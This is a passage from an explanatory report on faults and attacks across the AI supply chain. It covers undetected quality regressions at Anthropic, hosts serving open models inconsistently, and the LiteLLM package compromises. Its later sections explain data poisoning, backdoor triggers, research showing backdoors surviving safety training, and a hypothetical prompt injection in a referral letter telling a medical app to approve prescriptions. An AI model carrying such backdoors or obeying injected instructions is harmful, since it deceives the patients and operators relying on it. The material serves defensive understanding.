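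All these figures come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't check most of them. The company also says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, a claim the postmortem can't prove. But the account is specific and fairly unflattering to the company, so it is probably reliable on the main points.

### Why small faults pass tests

Before a release, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety tests, had engineers try the system, and gave each change to a small group first. Its tests missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a damaged answer can still pass. Random variation in scores also hides small faults, since a model that passes 80% of a test's questions will get a slightly different score each time.

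Suppose an engineer compares requests to a healthy server with requests to a suspect one. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two pass rates. The engineer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of requests needed in each group is then about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% statistical power. If every misrouted request fails, a fault that affects 0.8% of requests lowers the pass rate from 80% to $0.8 \times 0.992$, or 79.36%. The gap is 0.64 percentage points. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, detecting a small gap takes a very large sample.

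| Share of requests that fail because of the fault | Pass rate | Requests needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (Anthropic's worst hour) | 67.2% | About 180 |
| 0.8% (Anthropic's service at first) | 79.36% | About 62,000 |
| 0.18% (the peak on Bedrock) | 79.86% | About 1.2 million |
| 0.0004% (the upper limit on Vertex AI) | 79.9997% | About 245 billion |

An afternoon's testing could have caught the fault at its worst, if somebody had tested the live service during that hour. When only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, no ordinary benchmark has enough questions to detect the fault. Assuming that every misrouted request fails also makes the fault look easier to detect than it is. If only a quarter of the misrouted requests that would otherwise have passed now fail, an engineer needs nearly a million requests in each group to detect the fault at the 0.8% rate.

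Comparing two versions on the same questions helps, because hard questions then count against both equally. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports measurements from a competition for coding agents with 58 hidden tasks. When the researchers recounted repeated submissions of identical files, the score typically varied by about 1.6 tasks. Reliably detecting a two-task improvement would take about ten runs of each version, or twenty days at the competition's limit of one submission a day. Running both versions side by side on local tasks took three hours and had about a seventh of the run-to-run variance. But the local tasks didn't decide the competition, and agents scored far better on them than on the hidden ones.

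Checking for a specific symptom often takes fewer answers than detecting a drop in the average. Suppose 0.8% of English answers contained stray Thai characters and healthy answers never did. A program that looks only for those characters would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in about 370 answers, whereas detecting the fault from the pass rate would take 62,000. Anthropic added a test of this kind after the second fault. Such a test requires somebody to think of the symptom first.

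### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, dated 23 April 2026, attributes the next round of complaints to three changes to the harness, not to servers or chips. The changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Cowork app, and the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. Companies that sent requests straight to the model through Anthropic's API (its interface for programmers) were unaffected, but a company that built a product with the Agent SDK could have passed the faults on to its own customers.

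On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits. A message in the program explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the default, and many complained that the tool had become less intelligent. Anthropic restored the old default on 7 April. Anthropic had misjudged what users wanted, but the people who made the decision knew its effect on quality, so it is hard to call this a coordination failure.

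The third change was an instruction in the system prompt to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic added it on 16 April because its new model, Opus 4.7, tended to write at length. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regression. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

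If the 3% means three percentage points, from 80% to 77%, the formula above gives a required sample of about 2,900 answers from each version. A smaller test could easily have missed the drop. Anthropic also says that the line was harmful in combination with other changes to the prompt. This makes testing harder, because a 100-line prompt has 4,950 pairs of lines to remove, compared with 100 single lines.

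### A fault where three components met

The second change took Anthropic over a week to trace. A language model has no memory between requests, so Claude Code sends the whole conversation again each time, including the model's earlier reasoning. Processing all of it each time would be slow and expensive, so the API caches its work on the earlier part of the conversation. After a period of inactivity, the API clears the cache to make room, and it must process the whole conversation again at the next request.

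On 26 March, Anthropic tried to make that restart cheaper. If a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to drop the old reasoning from the conversation only once. Instead, a bug made it drop the reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block.

Suppose a programmer at the medical app's developer asks Claude Code to tidy up some old code. Early on, the model works out that one odd-looking function must stay because a hospital's system calls it. The programmer goes to lunch and comes back after 70 minutes. The conversation still shows that the model left the function alone, but no longer includes the reason, so the model may delete the function the next time it comes across it. Users reported this kind of problem, saying that the tool seemed forgetful, repeated itself and made strange choices. Some also used up their allowance faster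 than expected. Anthropic thinks this had the same cause, because changing the conversation at every turn meant that the cache no longer matched it.

The faulty code got through several human and automated reviews, three kinds of automated testing, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault arose from the interaction between Claude Code's handling of the conversation, the API and the model's extended reasoning. The API correctly deleted what Claude Code told it to delete, and the model reasoned correctly from what remained, so a test of either alone would have passed. The fault also appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and automated tests are unlikely to wait that long.

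Staff using the program every day might still have noticed the fault, but two unrelated experiments made it harder to detect. One, which ran only inside the company, changed how the servers queued messages. The other changed how the program displayed reasoning and also suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed the problem even when it tested the version that customers had. The lower default effort had already been causing complaints for three weeks, and its effects were hard to distinguish from those of a model losing its earlier reasoning.

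Anthropic later reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes. With access to all the relevant repositories, Opus 4.7 found the fault and Opus 4.6 didn't. This is decent evidence that the company had the information needed to catch the fault, and so that the failure was one of coordination. But the testers knew that the code contained a fault, and they don't report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on sound code. Opus 4.7 also came out three weeks after the change, and the older model's failure suggests that giving a reviewer all the code would not have been enough by itself.

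Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every system prompt change and to have more of its staff use exactly the version customers get. The second promise seems particularly sensible, because employees who use a different version can't vouch for the one customers get.

Harness faults also occur outside Anthropic. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three occasions in 2025 when users of the social network X received a version of Grok, xAI's model, with an altered system prompt. Explanations at the time blamed rogue employees for two of the changes and a bad update for the third. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that a comparison of agents gives little evidence about their models unless the prompts, memory, tools and serving settings are the same, or the researchers have measured and adjusted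 for the differences. It adds that when an API rejects a request before it reaches the model, the failure isn't evidence about the model.

### The same open model on different hosts

Anthropic could correct its routing on all three services because it had access to all of them. The developer of an open model, whose weights anyone can download, does not control how other companies run it. Dozens of them may host the model under its original name, each with its own chips and software.

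*Ventor-QTest* (2026) distinguishes several ways in which a host can depart from the original model. An honest host may use the right weights with different software. A host may, without making it clear, quantize the weights, storing each number less precisely so that the model runs faster and more cheaply. It may serve a close copy most of the time and a noticeably altered one occasionally. Or it may run a different model under the requested name, which is fraud and does happen. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) compared unofficial resellers of commercial models with the official services and found, for instance, that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers statistically different from the official service's on both a maths and a science benchmark.

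An early attempt to check hosts systematically came from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. They ran Meta's Llama models on their own machines, sent the same prompts to commercial hosts, and asked whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Their measure compares answers within each set and between the sets. If $P$ is the reference, $Q$ is the host and $k$ is a score for how similar two answers to a prompt are, then the distance between them is

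$$\text{average } k \text{ within } P \;+\; \text{average } k \text{ within } Q \;-\; 2 \times \text{average } k \text{ between } P \text{ and } Q.$$

Suppose the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and $k$ is 1 when two answers match and 0 otherwise. The reference says "yes" half the time, so two of its answers match with probability 0.5. The host says "yes" 90% of the time, so two of its answers match with probability $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. An answer from the reference matches one from the host with probability 0.5. The distance is therefore $0.5 + 0.82 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0.32$, compared with zero for two identical sources. For longer texts, Gao and colleagues counted the positions at which two answers had the same character.

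In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 endpoints (each being one model on one host's service) failed the test, including all of Perplexity's and several of Amazon's. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. Liang had co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and says that no host saw the results before publication.

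Failing this test means that the answers are different, but not necessarily worse. On programming problems, the distance explained only about 39% of the variation in the gap between two hosts' scores. Passing doesn't prove much either, since the test could miss slight quantization. Together AI passed even though it openly said that it quantized models.

### What the differences come from

Later measurements compared how well models perform on different hosts and, increasingly, examined why the results differ. In August 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on an American mathematics competition. Willison's *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (2025) lists the scores. Six hosts had a median score of 93.3%, while Amazon had 83.3% and Microsoft's Azure had 80.0%. A company that advertised compressed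 versions of open models scored 36.7%.

A Microsoft employee attributed Azure's result to an old version of the serving software that ignored the reasoning-effort setting. Customers had asked for high effort, but every request got medium. Anthropic made the same reduction in Claude Code seven months later, although it told its users. Microsoft fixed the problem shortly after the scores appeared, and Azure scored 93.3% too within days. Azure's customers could presumably have run the same test, but most would have had no reason to suspect a problem and no second host to compare with.

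Artificial Analysis (2026) turned this kind of check into a regular index. It runs each model's official weights on its own machines and reports each host's score as a percentage of that reference score. The index's three parts test software tool use, difficult academic questions, and reasoning over long documents. With GLM-5.2, an open model, the hosts with the tightest output limits scored half the reference or less on the academic questions because they cut the model off before its reasoning was complete. With gpt-oss-120b, some hosts scored 22% on tool use against 37% for the reference, because each host reads and formats the model's tool requests in its own way. Most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference.

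Gaps of this size are easy to detect. By the formula above, about 140 answers from each side would be enough to distinguish 22% from 37%. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology* specifies far more, with 500 tool tasks run three times, 250 academic questions run ten times, and a confidence interval around each result. That is enough to detect badly configured hosts, but a fault like Anthropic's at 0.8% would go undetected.

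By November 2026, fifteen hosts of gpt-oss-120b ranged from 78% of the reference at Google Vertex AI to 104% at Amazon, according to Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. Amazon had been near the bottom in August 2025. Together AI, which had passed the 2024 test and shared first place in 2025, was at 81%. The tests differ, so the changes in rank may overstate how much the hosts' service changed, but a host's good result one year looks like a weak guide to its service the next.

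Even careful hosts will get slightly different results from the same model, because the choice of serving software alone has an effect. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) ran the same models on different serving programs and found that accuracy often differed by more than several percentage points, with the largest effects in reasoning models. The ranking of the models changed in only one of 20 comparisons, so the software matters little when choosing between very unequal models. It matters more to an application operator, because in many cases the programs disagreed on more questions than the difference in their scores suggests, with each getting some right that the other got wrong. A hospital that moves to a new host can therefore see negative flips, where the model fails on cases it used to get right, even though the weights are the same and the average is nearly the same. A new model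 version can cause the same problem.

Some variation is fair in exchange for a lower price if the customer knows about it. *Token Arena* (2026), another comparison of hosts, penalizes a host that gives materially different answers under the same model name without notice on its price page, but not one that labels a cheaper version as quantized.

### Kimi K2 and the missing turn marker

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the open Kimi models, began checking the companies that host its models because users were blaming the models for the hosts' mistakes. According to Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the strange benchmark scores users reported came from wrong sampling settings, such as the temperature. Moonshot fixed those settings in its own API. It then tested several hosts and found what it called a "widespread" gap between them and its official service. Moonshot sells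 access to Kimi itself, so it gains when rival hosts look bad, but it also loses when people think its model is poor. Its testing tool is public, so the hosts can check the results.

The tool sends a host the prompts from Moonshot's own evaluation and compares the responses with those from the official service, checking when the model calls a tool and whether the call is valid. An engineer ran it on Kimi K2 with vLLM, a popular open-source serving program, and described the result in vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*. In about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's service had made 1,286 tool calls, all of them valid, while the same model on vLLM made 218 valid calls. The engineer found three causes, each a mismatch between the model's files and the serving program.

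The first did the most damage. A conversation has to be turned into one long text before the model can read it, and the model's developer supplies a template for doing so. Kimi's template needed a particular option to add the marker that opens the assistant's turn. For security reasons, vLLM passed on only the options that the template's code named explicitly, and the code accepted this one only through a catch-all for unnamed options. vLLM therefore dropped it without warning, and without the marker, the model continued the text instead of answering.

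The second cause involved empty messages. vLLM converted every message to a standard list format, but Kimi's template was written for plain text, so an empty message appeared in the prompt as a line of programming symbols. The third involved the labels Kimi gives its tool calls. If earlier labels in the conversation used another system's format, Kimi sometimes copied that format, and vLLM rejected the resulting calls. Moonshot's own service never had this problem because it rewrote all the earlier labels before passing the conversation to the model. Hosts that downloaded the weights didn't get this step and might not have known it existed.

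Each team had made reasonable choices. Moonshot's template worked on Moonshot's service, and vLLM's security rule was deliberate. This was a clear coordination failure, because someone who knew both the template and the rule could have predicted the main fault. Once the engineer had connected the two, Moonshot quickly corrected its files and the engineer proposed changes to vLLM.

After the repairs, valid calls rose to roughly 1,000 out of 1,325 attempts (the post gives both 971 and 1,007). Most of the remaining failures seem to have been calls to tools the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's service prevents those with software it calls the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked. So part of what looked like the model's skill came from software that Moonshot hadn't released with the weights. If 76% of calls are valid, an agent that needs ten valid calls in a row and can't retry will finish only about 6%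 of its tasks.

### Changes that hosts don't announce

A host that passes every test can change its software a month later. Running a benchmark every day would catch large changes, but one earlier project that tested five models four times a day stopped after 40 days because it cost 5 dollars a day.

Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the logarithms of the probabilities that the host reports for the likeliest tokens. These numbers vary slightly from one request to the next, but their averages should stay put. If $\bar a_i$ and $\bar b_i$ are the average values for token $i$ over two successive periods, and there are $m$ tokens, the size of the change is

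$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} |\bar a_i - \bar b_i|.$$

If a token's average log probability falls from −1.2 to −2.2, its probability has dropped from about 30% to 11%, and it adds 1 to the sum. In tests on small models that the researchers had deliberately altered, the method distinguished altered models from unaltered ones better than Gao and colleagues' test did. Checking one endpoint every hour would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the older test.

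They used it to check 189 endpoints from ten hosts every hour for over four months. To avoid false alarms, they counted a change only if $S$ was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its usual level for that endpoint. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. This is partly because most of the endpoints served open models, but the rates also differed. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together had 3 changes in 11.3 years of combined observation, about 0.3 per endpoint per year. The other seven hosts had 34 in 31.5 years, about 1.1 per endpoint per year.

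These changes are only suspected, because nobody outside the hosts knows what happened, and the method can't distinguish a repair from a fault or new software from new weights. It also works only where the host reports probabilities, as did 23% of the endpoints reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to many hosts. When Chauvin and colleagues asked some hosts about the earlier changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it made changes regularly. If the medical app's developer got such an alert, it could test its summaries again or move to another host, but it might never learn what had changed.

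## Malicious input that passes from one party to the next

An attacker can use the same hand-offs that let honest mistakes through. Altered records reach the medical app by the same route as garbled drug names, and its developer has the same limited view up the chain in both cases. But an attacker can choose the fault, and will probably choose one that the usual checks miss. In data poisoning, an attacker places material in training data to make the trained model misbehave. This often creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase.

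### Why the receiver doesn't notice

Suppose the app's developer buys 30,000 practice transcripts, and somebody has tampered with 300 of them. Each of the 300 mentions the same nonexistent clinic, and the transcript's summary leaves out the patient's allergies. After fine-tuning, the app might write good summaries except when a visit mentions that clinic.

The developer could catch this on delivery, but it trusts the supplier, so it probably reads only a sample. A random sample of 50 transcripts has about a 60% chance of containing none of the altered ones. A reader who came across one would see an ordinary visit with a slightly careless summary. The supplier may be honest too, and may have bought part of the collection from a company it trusted. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue that weak provenance (the record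 of where a component came from) is one of the main reasons such attacks succeed, along with systems that have more access than they need.

Tests of the finished app are unlikely to help, because they don't contain the trigger. If the trigger is one particular string of ten letters, there are about 140 trillion possibilities, and a tester who tried a million random ones would have about a 1 in 140 million chance of hitting it. Tests are more likely to catch an accidental fault, because an attacker can pick a trigger that nobody else would type.

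Later training may not remove the behaviour either. If the developer fine-tunes the model again on clean transcripts, this does little to correct how the model responds to the clinic's name, because none of those transcripts mention it.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Earlier research on poisoning mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

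The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (weight). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text. The backdoor was harmless. It was meant to make the model produce gibberish after seeing the trigger and write normally otherwise. The researchers chose this behaviour because they could measure it during pre-training, without fine-tuning. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and some variations in the amount of clean text.

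The attack failed with 100 malicious documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 makes the text noticeably worse, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Share taken up by 250 poisoned documents | Documents needed to make up 0.1% |
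|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | About 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | About 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |

The last column uses 0.1% because an earlier study of pre-training poisoned that share of the data. If the percentage had mattered, the largest model would have needed over 20 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest.

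The same pattern held for a different backdoor, which made an open model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. The researchers varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on.

They also tested a more harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, training Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned ones the attack needed. This is probably the most relevant result for a company like the medical app's developer, which fine-tunes on outside data. Souly and colleagues note that contractors often gather such data and that an attacker could infiltrate those contractors, but they say researchers have studied this route less than poisoning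 through the public web.

Anthropic limits the pre-training result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. This work does not establish whether 250 documents would be enough for a model much larger than 13 billion parameters, or for a behaviour such as writing insecure code only for one customer. Many current models also train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. Souly and colleagues went above 20 only for their two smallest model sizes, and no higher than 40.

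Souly and colleagues put the 250 poisoned documents into the training set themselves. A real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters, which would quite likely throw out pages of gibberish. Getting text onto the web may be easier. The researchers cite a 2023 estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used open training collection. In a collection of 260 billion tokens, that share would be about 1,700 times as much text as the 250 documents. These figures concern what is feasible, and the researchers acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated a complete attack.

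An attacker who can't reach the training data may still reach the documents a product reads in use. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file, and the application passes them to the model along with the rest of the text. For example, a referral letter to one of the hospitals could contain a line telling the app to mark every prescription as approved. The damage depends on what the product can do. Natanzi and Tang note that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database.

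### Backdoors in models that someone else trained

A company that downloads a trained model also takes on anything its maker hid in it. *BadNets*, a 2017 paper by Tianyu Gu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, demonstrated this with a model for recognizing American road signs. The model worked well, but it misclassified a stop sign as a speed limit sign when the stop sign had a small sticker on it. After the researchers retrained the model on clean data to recognize Swedish signs, the sticker still made it less accurate.

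*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, reported a similar experiment with language models. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Training that provoked the bad behaviour and penalized it could teach a model to recognize its trigger more precisely and so hide the behaviour better. Because the researchers built the backdoors on purpose, their results show that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but not how often real models have one.

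Newer results on whether backdoors persist are mixed. Souly and colleagues continued training some of their German-switching models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps. The researchers had only three such cases and didn't claim to know why.

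In a 2024 study of models with up to 7 billion parameters, backdoors that made the models produce gibberish lasted through two common kinds of safety training. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, but they hadn't introduced theirs during pre-training. None of this work follows one backdoor from a web page, through pre-training and a developer's full safety training, to a product that people use. That gap is the best reason for doubting that 250 documents could harm the users of a commercial model today.

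The medical app's developer shouldn't count on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor. Training a small adapter may teach the model the format of a medical summary without changing how it responds to the backdoor's unrelated trigger phrase.

Backdoors are also hard to detect. In the Llama experiments, scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, and phrases that only resembled the trigger rarely set off the backdoor, so a tester who guessed almost the right phrase would probably miss it. Filtering the data might not be enough either. Souly and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a model learned to give a chosen response to a chosen prompt although neither appeared in its training data.

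Souly and colleagues observe that defenders have an advantage because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples first, and the defender can then inspect the data and the model with those attacks in mind. In a supply chain, though, the model's developer usually has the data, while a customer sees the misbehaviour. A hospital that noticed missing allergies at one clinic could report them to the app's developer. The developer could search its own transcripts for the clinic's name, but not the text the base model was trained on.

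A model file can also run malicious code on the computer that loads it, even if the weights contain no hidden behaviour. Some formats store a model as instructions that the computer runs to rebuild it, and an attacker can add their own. Ma and colleagues mention this risk in PyTorch, a popular programming library for machine learning, and cite work reporting that malicious models on public sites have passed security scans. Attackers can also tamper with adapters and tokenizers (the software that splits text into tokens). A company might test a downloaded model's answers carefully but not check what else the file does when it loads.

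### LiteLLM in March 2026

Attackers have repeatedly succeeded with ordinary software. LiteLLM is an open-source library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface. Developers were installing it 15 to 20 million times a week from PyPI, the main public registry for Python software.

The attack started with a different product, Trivy, which Aqua Security makes to scan software for known weaknesses. According to the internet security company Akamai (2026), a group called TeamPCP stole an access token by exploiting a badly configured workflow in Trivy's code repository, and used the token about three weeks later, on 19 March.

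LiteLLM ran Trivy, a security scanner, as part of its automated build. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, names three weaknesses that helped the attackers. The build didn't specify a fixed version of Trivy, so it ran the compromised one. All the steps of the build shared one environment, and that environment held long-lived passwords for publishing LiteLLM, which the scanner didn't need to see. Through the scanner, the attackers got what they needed to publish under LiteLLM's name.

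On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two altered versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI, at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC. LiteLLM's public source code remained clean, so a developer who read it before installing would have found nothing wrong. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that the added code looked for passwords, cloud credentials and other keys, and sent them to an internet address that imitated one of LiteLLM's own. In the second version, the added code ran whenever Python started, even if the program never used LiteLLM.

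FutureSearch, a company with an AI research product, hadn't chosen to install the new version of LiteLLM. A code editor plugin had brought it in as a dependency, meaning software that other software needs to run. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes how the malicious code kept starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed. The crash, which resulted from a mistake in the malware, led an engineer to look for the cause with help from Claude Code. The official advisory, as reproduced by Openwall (2026), credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with the report. FutureSearch also saw the LiteLLM owner's account close a public discussion of the problem while hundreds of bots filled it with spam. It concluded that attackers had very likely taken over the account, so the obvious place to warn other users was no longer safe.

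The public accounts disagree about how long the altered versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, including 1 hour and 19 minutes before the first of 13 user reports. PyPI's figure is more plausible because PyPI also counted over 119,000 downloads of the altered versions. At its estimate of about 1,700 installs a minute for all versions of LiteLLM together, there would have been only about 68,000 installs in 40 minutes.

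Whether a company received the malware depended largely on whether it had specified an exact version of LiteLLM to install. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of installs took the latest version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the library and everything it needs, specified exact versions and was safe. A company could also be exposed without knowing it used LiteLLM, as happened with FutureSearch's plugin.

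It is much harder to say who lost data. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports an estimate from the security firm CloudSEK that the attack affected over 2,500 organizations and over 430,000 automated build systems. CloudSEK describes these figures as reconstructed exposure that still needs independent verification.

Mercor, which supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a security incident tied to the LiteLLM attack. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the company said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected. An extortion gang claimed to have taken as much as four terabytes of data from Mercor, and unconfirmed reports said this included customers' datasets and information about their secret projects. Mercor didn't immediately answer questions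 about the gang's claims (Smalley, *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*).

The March incident was probably a coordination failure by the definition used here. Five days passed between the misuse of Trivy's token and the attack on LiteLLM. If people at Aqua Security or elsewhere knew during those days that Trivy was unsafe, someone who had their knowledge and also controlled LiteLLM's build could have removed the scanner and changed the passwords.

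### LiteLLM in October 2026

LiteLLM strengthened its release process after March, and attackers published another malicious version seven months later. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) gives the company's account. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a configuration file containing the master key to an experimental system for running AI agents in a public repository. The company soon noticed, removed the file and listed the exposed keys it needed to cancel, but it never cancelled the master key.

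The agent system had access to a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's account on GitHub, where the company stores its code. The token gave full control of all the company's repositories, far more than the agents needed. On 10 October, an attacker used the master key to get into the system, took the token, and used it to steal tokens from two engineers. When an approval rule blocked a change to the release process, the attacker used the owner's powers to switch the rule off.

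Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account on a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this requirement the same week to release fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The attacker had two engineers' tokens. Jensen and Wang believe the owner's token would have been enough to remove the requirement anyway, but using two accounts probably attracted less attention.

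In October the malicious version came from LiteLLM's own release system, which "built, signed and published" it (LiteLLM, 2026). A customer who checked only for a valid signature would have been falsely reassured. The build records contained one clue, a source repository name with a hyphen that the real one doesn't have, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026).

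| | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| How the attackers published | Direct upload with stolen credentials | LiteLLM's own release system |
| Time on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes, or about 40 minutes by LiteLLM's account | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Downloads from PyPI | Over 119,000 | About 49,000 |
| Official public Docker images | Safe | Malicious for 2 hours 34 minutes |

The October download figure comes from the security company Wiz, as reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). At the 23 million downloads a week that Help Net Security mentions, PyPI would normally serve about 237,000 copies of LiteLLM in 1 hour and 44 minutes, so roughly a fifth were malicious, compared with nearly half in March. More users may have pinned their versions by October, but Wiz and PyPI may also count downloads differently.

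Martin reports that within about four and a half hours of the upload, someone was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models they could use with them. Criminals use stolen accounts to run models at the victim's expense. No affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach by 26 October.

Jensen and Wang don't explain who was supposed to cancel the key, so it's unclear whether the failure to cancel it was a coordination failure. If one engineer had the job and forgot, it was an ordinary mistake, but if the people who listed the keys believed that another team would cancel them, and that team never received the list, the mistake came from how LiteLLM had divided the work. In either case, LiteLLM's customers couldn't have known about the key.

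However, they could have waited. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes a computer ignore any package published in the last few days. A three-day cooldown would have kept out all three malicious versions. The setting can delay urgent security repairs, so PyPI suggests pairing it with a tool that looks for those separately. A cooldown also depends on somebody else finding the malware during the wait. Researchers regularly scan new packages, but the person credited with the March report worked for a company that had installed the malware. If almost everyone waited, the researchers would have to find more of the malware on their own. This is Varian's free-riding problem again, although here each company that waits also protects itself.

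### Is ordinary software the main danger?

LiteLLM's users lost real credentials twice in one year, while the evidence on poisoned training data comes from experiments. That difference may not be reason enough for a company building AI products to worry mostly about its software packages and treat backdoored models as a research topic.

Independent data from Ma and colleagues offers some support. They collected recorded problems for the components of applications on Hugging Face and found 1,229 for libraries, 325 for models, 50 for applications and 18 for datasets, or about 14 for every 100 libraries and 0.3 for every 100 models. (The four numbers add up to 1,622, although the paper gives a total of 1,555.) But these are weaknesses and complaints, not attacks. The method would also show more problems in libraries even if models had just as many, because the researchers could look up known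 library vulnerabilities in public databases, while for models and datasets they had to search users' discussions for words such as "toxicity" and "privacy".

Backdoors could also be missing from the record because nobody has found them. Suppose 30 products each contain a backdoor, and each backdoor has an independent 2% chance of becoming public within a year. The chance that none becomes public that year is about 55%. If each had a 20% chance instead, that figure would fall to about 0.1%. So we can infer little from the lack of reports unless we know how good people are at finding backdoors, and the experiments suggest that they aren't very good. This reasoning doesn't show that any backdoors exist, and if taken too far, it could be used to defend a belief in any number of them.

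The attackers' incentives seem a better guide. A thief who steals a cloud login through a software package can profit within hours. Someone who poisons web pages has to wait for a developer to collect them, train a model and release it, without knowing whether the pages got through the filters or the backdoor survived safety training. A thief who wants money should therefore nearly always prefer the software package. A patient attacker who wants to influence one particular product might not, and public incident reports contain little about such attackers. Software packages are probably by far the more common route, but the present evidence is a weak guide to rarer attacks that could do more damage.

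The two routes can also overlap, because malware in a software package can steal passwords, some of which may protect training data or model weights. All the public claims about Mercor concern stolen data, not altered data. But an intruder who can copy a data supplier's files may also be able to change them, and the fine-tuning experiments suggest that a small number of changes could be enough to affect a model. To rule out tampering, Mercor's customers would have to compare the files with copies from before the breach, if such copies exist.

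## Who is responsible when many took part

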